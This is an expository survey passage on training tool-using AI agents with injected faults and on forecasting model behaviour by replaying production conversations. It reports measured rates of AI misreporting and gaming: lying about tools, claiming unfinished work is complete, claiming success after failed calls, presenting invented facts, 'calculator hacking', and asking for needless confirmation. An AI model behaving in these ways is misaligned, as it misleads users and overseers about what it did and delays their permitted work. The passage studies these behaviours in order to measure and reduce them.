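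Randomizing a robot's friction differs from injecting faults into a simulated shop in two ways. First, friction is a number, so a wide enough range will contain the real value, whereas shop faults are separate kinds of event, and adding more misspellings will never produce a merged account. Second, randomizing friction leaves the goal unchanged, because a solved cube is solved on any surface. Changing a name, a price or a tool reply can change which answer is correct, so the builder may also have to change the scorer.

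### How NoisyAgent adds noise

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a recipe called NoisyAgent. It starts with synthetic environments that have reliable tools and users who communicate clearly, then adds noise in five steps.

1. Before a rollout, a language model rewrites how the simulated user behaves. The user may leave a request vague, change or contradict it, or add irrelevant details. The user's underlying goal stays the same.
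2. During the rollout, the same model alters a random selection of tool replies. It may replace a reply with an error, cut it short, insert false information or pad it with needless detail.
3. The agent attempts each task 64 times. At most half of these rollouts contain noise, and the rest are clean.
4. The training software computes advantages separately for the clean and the noisy rollouts.
5. Training starts without noise. When the agent's success rate with one type of noise comes within 5 percentage points of its clean success rate, the software makes that noise harsher and adds it to more rollouts.

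With 32 clean and 32 noisy rollouts on a single task, chance can move the difference in success rate by more than 10 points, so the 5-point threshold is only useful for an average over many tasks. A small gap may also mean that the agent fails in both conditions. Before training, for example, Qwen3-8B completes 1.75 percent of the travel tasks in VitaBench without noise and 0.75 percent with it. This 1-point gap would meet the threshold, although the agent fails almost every task. Requiring a minimum clean success rate before adding noise would avoid this.

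### Separate advantages for clean and noisy rollouts

To see why the fourth step matters, suppose the refund agent attempts one task eight times. Four rollouts are clean and earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The other four contain time-outs and earn 1, 0, 0 and 0.

The clean group has a mean of 0.75 and the noisy group has a mean of 0.25. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.43. A clean success therefore has an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.43 \approx 0.58$, and a noisy success has an advantage of $(1-0.25)/0.43 \approx 1.73$. If the software pooled all eight rollouts, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5.

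| Rollout | Advantage with separate groups | Advantage with one pooled group |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | +0.58 | +1 |
| Clean failure | −1.73 | −1 |
| Noisy success | +1.73 | +1 |
| Noisy failure | −0.58 | −1 |

With pooling, the advantages of the clean rollouts add up to +2 and those of the noisy rollouts to −2. On balance, the update would discourage whatever the agent did in noisy sessions, including its sensible steps, merely because those sessions are harder. With separate groups, each total is zero. The one rollout that coped with the time-outs gets three times as much credit as a success in a clean session, and the agent is penalized less for failing in a noisy one.

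Within the noisy group, some rollouts are still harder than others by chance. One may meet a single time-out while another meets three misleading replies, yet the formula treats both as equally hard. The problem with the timed-out kettle refund is therefore smaller but doesn't disappear.

### What NoisyAgent learned

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They built NoisyAgent on GSPO, a relative of GRPO that limits updates at the level of the whole rollout instead of the individual token. For comparison, they also trained the models with GSPO on clean rollouts only. The table gives the smaller model's results on tasks from τ²-bench (the first three rows) and VitaBench. The noisy versions of these tasks come from *AgentNoiseBench*.

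| Success rate, percent | Noisy test: untrained | Clean training | NoisyAgent | Clean test: untrained | Clean training | NoisyAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 24.1 | 31.8 | 36.4 | 35.3 | 46.5 | 47.6 |
| Airline | 23.0 | 32.5 | 38.0 | 27.0 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Telecom | 21.1 | 34.4 | 38.4 | 22.6 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Delivery | 11.8 | 16.0 | 21.5 | 13.8 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| In-store services | 8.5 | 15.0 | 16.3 | 15.5 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
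| Travel | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Compared with clean training, NoisyAgent raised the smaller model's score by an average of 3.8 points on the noisy tests and 1.3 points on the clean ones. For the larger model, the average gains were 4.7 and 1.8 points. The tables give no margins of error, and a gain of 1 point in a single row could be chance. NoisyAgent beat clean training in all 24 comparisons, which is more convincing than any one figure.

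Clean training did not make the agent worse at handling noise, since the untrained model had the lowest noisy score in every row. However, it raised the clean scores more than the noisy ones, so the gap between them widened in all six rows. In these environments, the agent's trouble with faults seems to come more from a lack of practice than from losing an ability it had before.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using the smaller model and the delivery tasks.

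| Success rate on delivery tasks, percent | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Without the gradual increase in noise | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Without noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| With noise in every rollout | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Without training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

The agent trained with noise in every rollout gained only 1 or 1.5 points and did worse than the agent trained without noise, even on the noisy test. Chen and colleagues conclude that uncontrolled noise destabilizes training. The gradual increase in noise added only about 1 point.

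The experiment doesn't show how much the separate advantages contribute. Measuring this would require a run with the same mixture of clean and noisy rollouts but a single pooled group. Removing every clean rollout also removes the clean success rate that the schedule depends on, so the result in that row may reflect the loss of more than one component.

On noisy retail tasks, the agent trained with injected noise made 11.4 tool calls per session, compared with 13.7 after clean training, and wrote about twice as much text. Chen and colleagues suggest that it avoids redundant calls and communicates more explicitly. It also wrote twice as much in clean sessions, which could annoy a customer with a simple request.

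Eight of the 12 people who developed NoisyAgent also worked on *AgentNoiseBench*, the benchmark used to test it. NoisyAgent's categories of training noise closely match those in the benchmark, so the results are good evidence that an agent can learn to handle familiar kinds of noise. Testing the same agent on noise designed by unrelated researchers would show whether it can handle other kinds too.

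### Noise in the training of a large model

Meituan, the Chinese company where several of NoisyAgent's developers work, has used a similar method on a much larger model. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes training a 560-billion-parameter model with noise added to user instructions and tool replies, while keeping every task solvable. As in NoisyAgent, the noise became harsher and more varied as the gap between clean and noisy performance narrowed.

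| Average success, percent | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |
| VitaBench | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

The method works on a large model as well as on small research models, and the pattern of results is the same. Training without noise raised the clean τ²-bench score by 8.3 points but the noisy one by only 3.4. Adding noise to training raised the noisy scores by a further 4.9 and 7.2 points and slightly improved the clean ones, but it still left a gap of 21 points on τ²-bench.

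The LongCat team generated the noise for these tests with their own automated pipeline, so their model may have had an advantage over competitors that had not been exposed to that style of noise. LongCat scored 67.1 percent on the noisy version of τ²-bench, just ahead of GLM-4.7 at 66.0 and GPT-5.2 at 65.0. GPT-5.2 lost fewer points to noise than LongCat because its clean score was lower, at 80.6. Much of LongCat's lead on the noisy test therefore comes from its ability on clean tasks.

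There is little evidence on other production models. Step-DeepResearch was also trained with deliberate tool failures, but the failure rate alone is not enough to determine how much they helped the agent.

### Learning from altered text and then meeting failed calls

Training for NoisyAgent and LongCat included failed tool calls, which also appeared in the tests. Zhou and colleagues set a harder test for ToolRL-DR, their version of domain randomization, by leaving errors during tool calls out of the training examples. A fixed example can't respond to what the agent does, and the omission let them check whether training on other faults would help with these errors. They kept ToolRL's training code and 3-billion-parameter starting model and changed only the examples. In the main version, they replaced all of the roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones, spread evenly over 16 kinds of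 change to wording, tool lists and the advertised cost or speed of tools.

Accuracy over all the altered tests rose from 0.404 with ordinary ToolRL to 0.463, while clean accuracy hardly changed, from 0.638 to 0.643. The agent did not get better at handling duplicate tools. But the accuracy it lost to runtime errors fell by about 27 percent, from 0.315 to 0.231, although its training included no such errors.

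Before any reinforcement learning, the model lost 0.237, almost the same as ToolRL-DR. It solved 37 percent of tasks after a runtime error, compared with 32 percent for ordinary ToolRL and 41 percent for ToolRL-DR. Most of ToolRL-DR's improvement over ordinary ToolRL therefore restored performance that clean training had lost, and the remaining 4 points are small compared with the uncertainty in the test. In the NoisyAgent results, by contrast, clean training improved performance under noise. This may be because ToolRL trains on single calls and NoisyAgent on whole sessions.

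Zhou and colleagues attribute the transfer to persistence. Their classification of failures shows what changed across the 1,194 tests with a runtime error.

| Outcome after the error | Ordinary ToolRL | ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | about 462 |
| No call, only text | 380 | about 240 |

ToolRL-DR gave up about 140 fewer times, making 106 more correct calls and about 34 more wrong ones. These counts fit the explanation, but they don't show why practice with altered text would make an agent more persistent. The scoring also favours persistence, because it rewards a retry even after credentials have expired. In a live shop, the 34 extra wrong calls could matter more than the 106 correct ones if they send money to the wrong person.

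In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only on altered wording and tool lists, then tested it on misleading cost and speed information. Accuracy rose from 18.8 to 23.0 percent. When they included such information in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3 percent, a gain nearly three times as large. A builder who knows of a common fault in production should therefore include it in the simulation rather than rely on training with other faults to prepare the model for it.

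ToolRL-DR worked well with altered data in every rollout, but NoisyAgent did badly with noise in every rollout, probably because the randomness enters at different points. In ToolRL-DR, all attempts at an altered task start from the same altered text, so differences in reward reflect what the agent did. In NoisyAgent, each rollout has its own random faults, so differences in reward partly reflect luck. A version of ToolRL-DR with half clean and half altered examples got almost identical results, so clean examples seem less important when all attempts at a task share the same noise.

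### Harder conditions in an invented world

A simulator can also make a task harder without breaking anything. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), a language model trained to predict how software responds replaces the training environment. Written instructions can make it return an occasional error, split a long result over several pages or complete only part of a batch operation.

For search agents, the Qwen Team created about 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a consistent database of invented facts, so the agent could not answer from memory. The simulator also kept complete answers out of its search snippets, so the agent had to open the full pages.

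The team then compared training in the fictional worlds with training on a live search engine, starting both from the same model. They tested the agents on WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that involve filling in a table with information from the real web. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the fictional worlds reached a score of 50.3 percent and the agent trained on the live search engine reached 45.6 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for the untrained model. Training in a simulation can therefore work better than training on a live search engine, even when the test uses the real web.

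The agents' habits suggest why. Both learned to search less, going from about five queries per task to 3.5. The agent trained in the fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent trained with live search opened only 1.5. Real snippets often contain enough to answer an easy question, so the live-search agent learned to stop there instead of opening more pages. WideSearch requires many precise facts, which suits an agent that reads full pages.

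This supports choosing difficulties that teach a useful habit, but it provides little evidence about typos or time-outs. The comparison is also limited because the two agents had to train on different questions (one set concerned invented facts) and 60 steps may be too few to show where live training would end up. A live environment with short snippets might have taught the same habit.

The Qwen Team did inject errors when training agents to use other tools. On MCPMark, a set of 127 tasks with several kinds of software, the starting model solved 21.5 percent. Training in simulation raised this to 24.6 percent without the control instructions and to 33.8 percent with them. On the Tool Decathlon benchmark, the score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 percent without the instructions and rose to 36.1 percent with them.

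Besides injecting errors, the instructions specified reply formats and the final state that a successful session should reach, so the errors may not explain all of these gains. The team attributes the failure of the uncontrolled version to the simulator having too little information to give faithful replies. Some of the benefit must therefore come from a more accurate simulation. A run with the same detailed instructions but no errors would show how much the errors added. These tasks also had no live-training comparison.

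### Learning recovery from examples

Agents can also learn to recover from errors through imitation rather than reinforcement learning. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to imitate more than 50,000 example sessions that included tool failures. They took sessions from an existing dataset, cut them off at the first error and had GPT-5 write a sensible continuation, such as retrying, correcting the format, switching tools or stopping. When the trained agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar case in a list of about 55 known failures and follows the recommended action.

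With Google's Gemma-3-12B as the starting model, an agent trained only on successful sessions recovered from 32.8 percent of failures, while PALADIN recovered from 89.7 percent. PALADIN's rate was 61.4 percent without the list it consults at run time, so about half of the gain came from looking up the answer during the task. A developer could change that list quickly, without another training run.

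The same experiment measured how often an agent claimed success after a failure. The untrained Gemma model did so after 71 percent of failures, the agent trained on successful sessions after 32 percent and PALADIN after 17 percent. Without the list, PALADIN's rate was 35 percent, slightly worse than the agent trained on successful sessions. The training examples alone taught the agent to keep working after an error, but apparently not to report the result more accurately.

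GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recoveries in the training data and graded the outcomes against guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. An agent trained to recover as GPT-5 does may therefore score better than one that recovers equally well in a different way. The paper also reports strong results on errors missing from the list, but most of the figures in that passage repeat those of the main test, so they add little evidence. Some of its figures for completed tasks also differ between the text and the main table.

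PALADIN helps explain why the small model that imitated clean tool calls in Zhou and colleagues' tests got only about 2 percent of tasks right after a runtime error. Imitation can evidently produce a less brittle agent if the examples include failures and good responses to them. The LongCat team also kept failed calls in the examples they used before reinforcement learning, but excluded those calls from the training signal so the model could learn from the steps that followed a mistake without learning to make it.

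### Rules for adding noise

*Injected faults should leave the task solvable.* If a fault removes the only route to the goal, every rollout fails and the group provides no training signal for GRPO. If this happens in only some rollouts, the agent is penalized for bad luck. NoisyAgent leaves the user's goal unchanged for this reason. As in the perturbation tests, the agent also needs some way to discover that a tool reply is false.

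A task in which every route is blocked still counts as solvable if the scorer gives credit for stopping and handing the case to a person.

*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes COVERT, a method built around keeping the scorer correct. Each training task begins with a simple request, one correct tool call and one correct answer. COVERT then changes the surroundings in six ways, four of which leave the correct call and answer unchanged. For example, it can refer to Tesla indirectly in a request for the company's share price, add similar tools, or bury the price in a long system log. A program can still check the result against the original answer.

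The other two changes need a different check. If the tool returns "Connection error" instead of the price, the agent no longer has any basis for the original answer. A scorer that still required that answer would reward only an agent that made up a price that happened to be correct. Xu and colleagues therefore use a small language model to judge whether the agent reported the failure. They also use this judge for requests that lack necessary details or that no tool can answer. They have not yet systematically checked how well it agrees with people.

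COVERT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 56.5 to 59.9 percent on BFCL and from 53.0 to 59.3 percent on another tool-use benchmark, ACEBench. These gains are weaker evidence for noise than the NoisyAgent results, because Xu and colleagues did not train a matching model on the unaltered tasks. Reinforcement learning without the added noise might have produced some of the improvement. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, accuracy fell from 15.6 to 14.9 percent. COVERT's tools return prepared replies and keep no record of earlier actions, so the agent couldn't practise dealing with the later effects of an error.

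The scorer also determines which response to an error the agent learns. An agent gets credit for reporting a failed call in COVERT and for repeating the call in *AgentRobustBench*. A shop needs an agent that does each in the right situation. The three scenarios of *BENCH2ROBUST* are a better model for training because the agent has to find out whether to retry, switch tools or stop.

*Matching production matters where it affects the agent's decision.* NoisyAgent and LongCat set the amount of noise according to how well the agent copes with it, so the final amount depends on the agent and may be unrelated to the amount in any real shop. That isn't always a problem, because the best response to a time-out doesn't depend on how many other sessions had one.

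The mix of causes behind time-outs matters more than their frequency. Suppose half of all time-outs in production clear on the second attempt and the rest last for an hour. If 95 percent clear on the second attempt in training, the agent will learn to retry too often, even if the simulation has the right number of time-outs. Builders can make time-outs ten times as common as in production, as long as they keep the same mix of causes and don't put so many in one session that the agent can tell it is in a simulation.

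### When a retry does harm

The most important of these causes is a request that succeeded before the connection failed. If the refund agent requests a 40-dollar refund and the shop sends the money but the confirmation gets lost, the agent sees the same message as it would if the shop had sent nothing. If the agent repeats the call, the shop sends another 40 dollars.

Let $p$ be the probability that a timed-out refund has already gone through. Count a single correct refund as worth 1, and let $L$ be the harm from a duplicate on the same scale. Checking the order before retrying costs $k$, because it takes time and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. If the check is reliable, it is worth $1-k$, while an immediate retry is worth

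$$(1-p) - pL = 1 - p(1+L)$$

Checking is therefore better when $p(1+L) > k$.

Suppose a correct refund earns a reward of 1, a duplicate refund earns −4, and checking before a retry subtracts 0.05. Checking is better whenever more than 1 percent of timed-out refunds have gone through. At 3 percent, the expected reward is 0.85 for an immediate retry and 0.95 for checking first.

Training can teach an agent to retry without checking in two ways. In many mock shops, a call that returns an error never changes anything, so $p$ is zero. An immediate retry is then worth 1 and the check 0.95. Even if the builder sets $p$ to the correct 3 percent, a scorer that gives 0 for a duplicate refund, as it does for any other failure, makes $L$ zero. The retry is then worth 0.97, still more than the check. To learn to check first, the agent needs a simulation in which some calls that return an error still take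 effect, and a reward that penalizes a duplicate more than an ordinary failure.

A simulator can easily include failures that hide a completed action if its noise generator works on tool replies. For example, it can let the refund tool run, keep the change to the database and replace the confirmation with a time-out. NoisyAgent's formula describes this kind of replacement, taking the tool's original reply as input and returning an altered one. If its software leaves the database change in place, some of its failures already hide a completed action. An environment that intercepts the call before it runs cannot train an agent to handle this case, because the action never takes place.

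Checking the order record before retrying a refund isn't enough when refunds are slow to appear there. Training tasks should include such delays and give credit for waiting or passing the case to a person. Retries may also keep an overloaded payment service overloaded when thousands of agents make them, which an agent alone in a mock shop never sees.

Software can make many of these retries safe without relying on the agent's judgement. The harness can attach a unique number to each intended refund and send the same number with every retry, so that the payment system can detect the duplicate and pay only once. This works only if the payment system supports such numbers and the harness can tell a retry from a new request, since a customer who returns two identical kettles is owed two identical refunds.

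## Replaying production records

In the training experiments above, researchers decided which faults an agent would meet. A developer whose agent already runs in production can instead use production traces, each of which is a log of the requests, tool calls and replies in one real session, in order. *Replay* means starting a new model from a situation in a trace and letting it continue. The faults in a trace are real, but the trace covers only the path the old agent took.

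### What a trace contains

Suppose a customer tells the refund agent that her "ketle" arrived broken. The agent searches for her account, gets two results and picks one. It calls `refund_item`, which times out, so it calls again and succeeds. The trace contains every message, call and reply in order, but only the few fields of the shop's database that the tools returned. It doesn't show whether the first refund went through, because the time-out looks the same either way. To find out how often timed-out refunds went through, the developer has to compare the traces with the payment company's records.

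The simplest use of traces is to count how often each fault occurs, which perturbation tests can't show. Recorded error messages can serve as templates for injected noise. A builder can copy real starting situations into a simulated environment, for example by adding a customer with two accounts to the mock shop. Traces can also provide test cases or training material for a new model.

*AT-AT* (2026) uses traces to improve the tools and leaves the agent unchanged. It reports better performance on several benchmarks, including three production tool servers at Netflix. If such edits change what a tool returns, an agent trained with the old version will have a different action set in deployment, so the training environment needs the same edits.

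### When the new model leaves the log

Replay works as long as the new model makes the same calls as the old one. If it calls `find_customer` with the same name, the harness can return the logged reply. But if the old agent repeated a refund after a time-out and the new model checks the order instead, the log has no reply to return.

Let $q$ be the probability that the new model's next action is equivalent to the logged one, given that all its earlier actions were. The probability that a run still matches the log after $t$ steps is $q^t$. With $q = 0.9$, this is 35 percent after 10 steps and 12 percent after 20. Even with $q = 0.99$, only 13 percent of runs match the log for 200 steps, and coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls in one session. The coupling argument in the theory above has the same form, but it compares one agent in two shops rather than two agents in one shop.

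Scoring only the runs that stay on the log doesn't solve this. Suppose the new model's improvement is that it checks the order after a time-out. Every run in which it does so leaves the log, so only runs in which it behaved like the old model are scored, and the results don't show the improvement.

### Three ways to continue

The developer therefore needs some way to handle actions that the log doesn't cover. The three main options introduce different errors.

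| Method | What happens after a new action | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Test only the next step | The test ends | The new model never faces the results of its own actions |
| Restore a snapshot | The real software runs on a copy of the old data | Parts of the copy are missing or out of date |
| Simulate the reply | A language model writes what the tool might have returned | The reply is plausible but wrong |

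Testing only the next step needs no environment. The new model reads the logged history and proposes an action, which is scored. But the old agent produced that history, so if it always confirmed the customer's identity first, the new model starts every later step with the identity confirmed, even if it would have skipped the check. The test therefore can't show whether the new model copes with its own mistakes, which is a condition of Ross and colleagues' bound for imitation learning.

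A snapshot lets the new model take any number of steps, but few production systems save a complete copy of their state at the start of every session. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) rebuilds workspaces for command-line agents from their trajectories and describes the process as "inherently lossy". It reads the logged file operations in order and restores each existing file to the earliest version that appears. The trajectories contain no direct trace of files the agent never opened, software it relied on without mentioning, or network resources. An agent then fills in the missing context, and a filter discards workspaces that still can't support the task.

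*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such a reconstruction works. The team sampled 20,000 traces from users of coding agents in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code, and turned 129 into test tasks. For each task, they rebuilt the user's files and software, ran the logged tool calls again and had a language model score each result from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the log. Agents then repaired whatever caused the low scores. In their own validation, the average score was 0.92 and human reviewers accepted 82.6 percent of the rebuilt workspaces. Some of the finished tasks still lacked essential files, which can stop a new agent from completing them.

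The replay score is also limited because it covers only calls that the old agent made. A workspace could reproduce all of them perfectly and still lack a file that a better agent would open. The score is therefore least informative about new actions, which are the reason the workspace had to be reconstructed.

Simulating the reply avoids the need for a snapshot, but the simulator may have to invent facts that decide the outcome. If the new refund agent checks the order after the time-out, the simulator has to report whether the first refund went through, which the trace doesn't show. Either answer would look realistic. If the simulator always reports that the refund didn't go through, checking looks like a waste of time, but if it always reports that it did, checking prevents a double payment every time.

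### Forecasting a release from old conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is the largest published test of replay. Williams and colleagues describe it in the paper cited above for its figures on evaluation awareness. The method is meant to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release, and it has five steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
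2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour, and use the measured rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

This test covers only the next step, which can include several tool calls before the final answer. In preliminary experiments, the team found no meaningful benefit from simulating further turns.

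The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. The team registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then revised them after improving the method but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

The main comparison is with "challenging prompts", which are production prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and challenging prompts in 7. Three of the six misses by challenging prompts were in one category, extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures in any model and so predicted no direction of change. A developer also can't know before release which categories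 will change a lot, and over all 27 cases the results were closer, with replay correct in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000. The table gives Williams and colleagues' results for six of the 20 categories, chosen here because they concern how a model carries out a task.

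| Incidents per 100,000 responses | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
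| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay did best in the first row, where it predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its worst forecast, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of the change wrong.

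The team had preregistered the hypothesis that replay would predict rates better than assuming they stay the same as for the previous model. The test did not support this. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score on the preregistered measure was slightly worse. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer in 8 of them. Replay therefore seems more useful for spotting large changes than for refining estimates of stable behaviour.

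### Where the forecasts went wrong

A replay forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model or because the replay environment differs from production. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the rate of misbehaviour when model $X$ writes the next response in conversations from model $Y$'s deployment, and let $r(X)$ be its real rate after release. The ratio of outcome to forecast is then

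$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X \to Y)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(X)}{r(X \to X)}}_{\text{environment}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X \to Y)}}_{\text{conversations}}$$

The first factor compares a model's real behaviour with a replay of its own conversations, so the model and its users are the same in both. The second keeps the replay environment the same and changes only the source of the conversations.

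Williams and colleagues found that the environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect replay environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They had generated the replayed responses through a different software pipeline from the one that serves users, and they suspect this was the main cause. They have since corrected it. Their result is unusually direct evidence that a copy of production can change a model's behaviour even when it starts from real conversations. Developers could check for this problem with little effort by replaying the current agent on its own traces before trusting a replay of the next one.

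Replay can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Replay can miss edge cases for the same reason. If one refund request in 10,000 involves a merged account and the agent pays the wrong person in a tenth of those, a replay of 200,000 requests contains two such payments on average and has a 14 percent chance of containing none. A developer who wants to test merged accounts should select those traces deliberately, then weight the results by how often such accounts occur in production.

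### Simulating tools for a coding agent

Replaying a chat mostly requires only one new response, but a coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services many times before it answers. Williams and colleagues tested this harder case on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions, and the researchers replayed them with GPT-5.5. Another copy of GPT-5.4 wrote the tool replies, because an unreleased model with live tools could leak data or damage systems, the kinds of risk the test was meant to reveal.

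These replies were easy to recognise when the simulator had no further help. Four aids raised its success rate in the comparison test described earlier from 11.6 to 49.5 percent.

The simulator can draw on the rest of the original session. If the new model makes a call that the old model also made, the simulator can return the logged result. If the call is only similar, the simulator can adapt that result. This also reproduces temporary faults, such as a service that was down during the original session. The log becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old model's.

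The second was the codebase as it stood at the time of the session, including files the employee had not yet saved to the project's version history. The simulator could run a command on this copy in an isolated container and return the real output, as long as the command didn't depend on the network or other outside systems. The third was a searchable database of calls and replies from other sessions, which showed what a given tool's output normally looks like. The fourth was read-only access to network services, which let the simulator look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

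The comparison test was fairly demanding, because the two continuations came from different models and the judge could have used differences in style to tell them apart. The team also spent eight rounds alternately improving the simulator's and the judge's instructions. But the judge was the same model as the simulator, and a stronger one might still find differences. The sessions came from the subset for which OpenAI had the complete code, so the result may not extend to agents whose environments are harder to copy.

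A simulated reply can also look real and be false, so comparing behaviour is a more useful check than comparing appearance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones, just about within the error bars by OpenAI's account. The replay predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but Williams and colleagues don't compare those predictions with what GPT-5.5 later did.

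The shop could give its simulator the same four aids: the original conversation, a copy of the order database from that day, a library of past tool replies and permission to look up parcels with the delivery company. Refunds would change only the copied database. The simulator could use the copy to look up most facts it would otherwise have to invent, including, if the copy has payment records, whether a timed-out refund had gone through.

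### Replay with public conversations

Outside researchers can't use this method on private logs, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. The OpenAI team had newer models write the final response in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

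*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a fuller account, covering five models. Its forecasts distinguished common failures from rare ones but were imprecise, with 95 percent falling within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. On replayed WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at roughly the rate seen in production, although the models in the original conversations could not have shown it. Replaying old conversations can therefore reveal faults that earlier models did not have, provided the conversations give the new model an opportunity to show them.

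The method works much less well for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than in the others. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, unless the two averages were calculated differently and a few extreme errors dominate the 37-fold figure. Larger errors for agents are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and some consist of a single greeting. A public collection of long sessions with tools would be more useful here than a larger collection of chats.

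### Training on recorded sessions

A test that replays production traces should sample them in their natural proportions so that its results predict production, whereas training benefits from extra copies of rare cases. A wrong tool reply slightly shifts a test's estimate, but during training the agent meets the same kind of wrong reply many times and can learn to exploit it. GRPO also needs many different attempts from the same starting point, and a log contains only one. A developer could instead train the new model to imitate the logged actions, but it would also learn the old agent's mistakes.

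Two recent projects build training environments from recorded sessions, but neither uses logs from an agent in production. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) presents Simia, which starts from example sessions made for benchmarks. About 5,000 of them match the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. GPT-5 and o4-mini are given one example at a time, along with the tool descriptions and rules, and write a complete new session, including the customer's messages and the tools' replies. This produced 90,000 sessions without running any shop software. In a second method, o4-mini simulates the tools' replies during reinforcement learning and judges whether the agent succeeded.

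Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on either original or simulated sessions, with the same number of each in every comparison. With 5,000 sessions, the simulated ones gave better results on τ²-bench. On two other sets of tasks, which had far fewer original sessions, the results were similar. Reinforcement learning with simulated tools also did slightly better than training in the real test environment of the OfficeBench office-work benchmark. The agent trained with simulated tools solved 64.7 percent of two-application tasks, compared with 60.8 percent for the one trained in the real environment, and 34.5 percent of three-application tasks, compared with 28.6 percent. Most of the published percentages fit sets of 51 and 55 tasks, so these differences may amount to two or three tasks each.

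Li and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from more detailed error messages. OfficeBench returns short, fixed errors, while the simulator's errors identify the problem, such as a meeting that overlaps with a lunch break. This detail can evidently speed up learning, but it creates a mismatch if the production calendar returns only a generic failure message. The agent would then need to practice with terse messages later.

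Simia's sessions are also clean. Its first filter discards example sessions in which the agent didn't complete the task, which removes many examples of failure. When the simulator has to produce a customer profile that the example lacks, it makes one up. In the published illustration, the customer lives at 123 Main St and has an email address at example.com, details that can reveal a simulation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator may introduce biases that differ from real deployment.

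*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from recordings of real phone apps. Consenting operators made the recordings while carrying out set tasks, so the sessions don't show ordinary use. The system built working copies of 50 apps from 1,570 recordings. Each recording shows one successful path, which often leaves the app's rules unclear. For example, one recording may show a home page for Xi'an and another a home page for Beijing, and a builder has to work out that these are the same page with a different city selected. Before writing any code, Trace2World combines all the recordings of an app into a single description of its behaviour and leaves out anything it can't determine from them.

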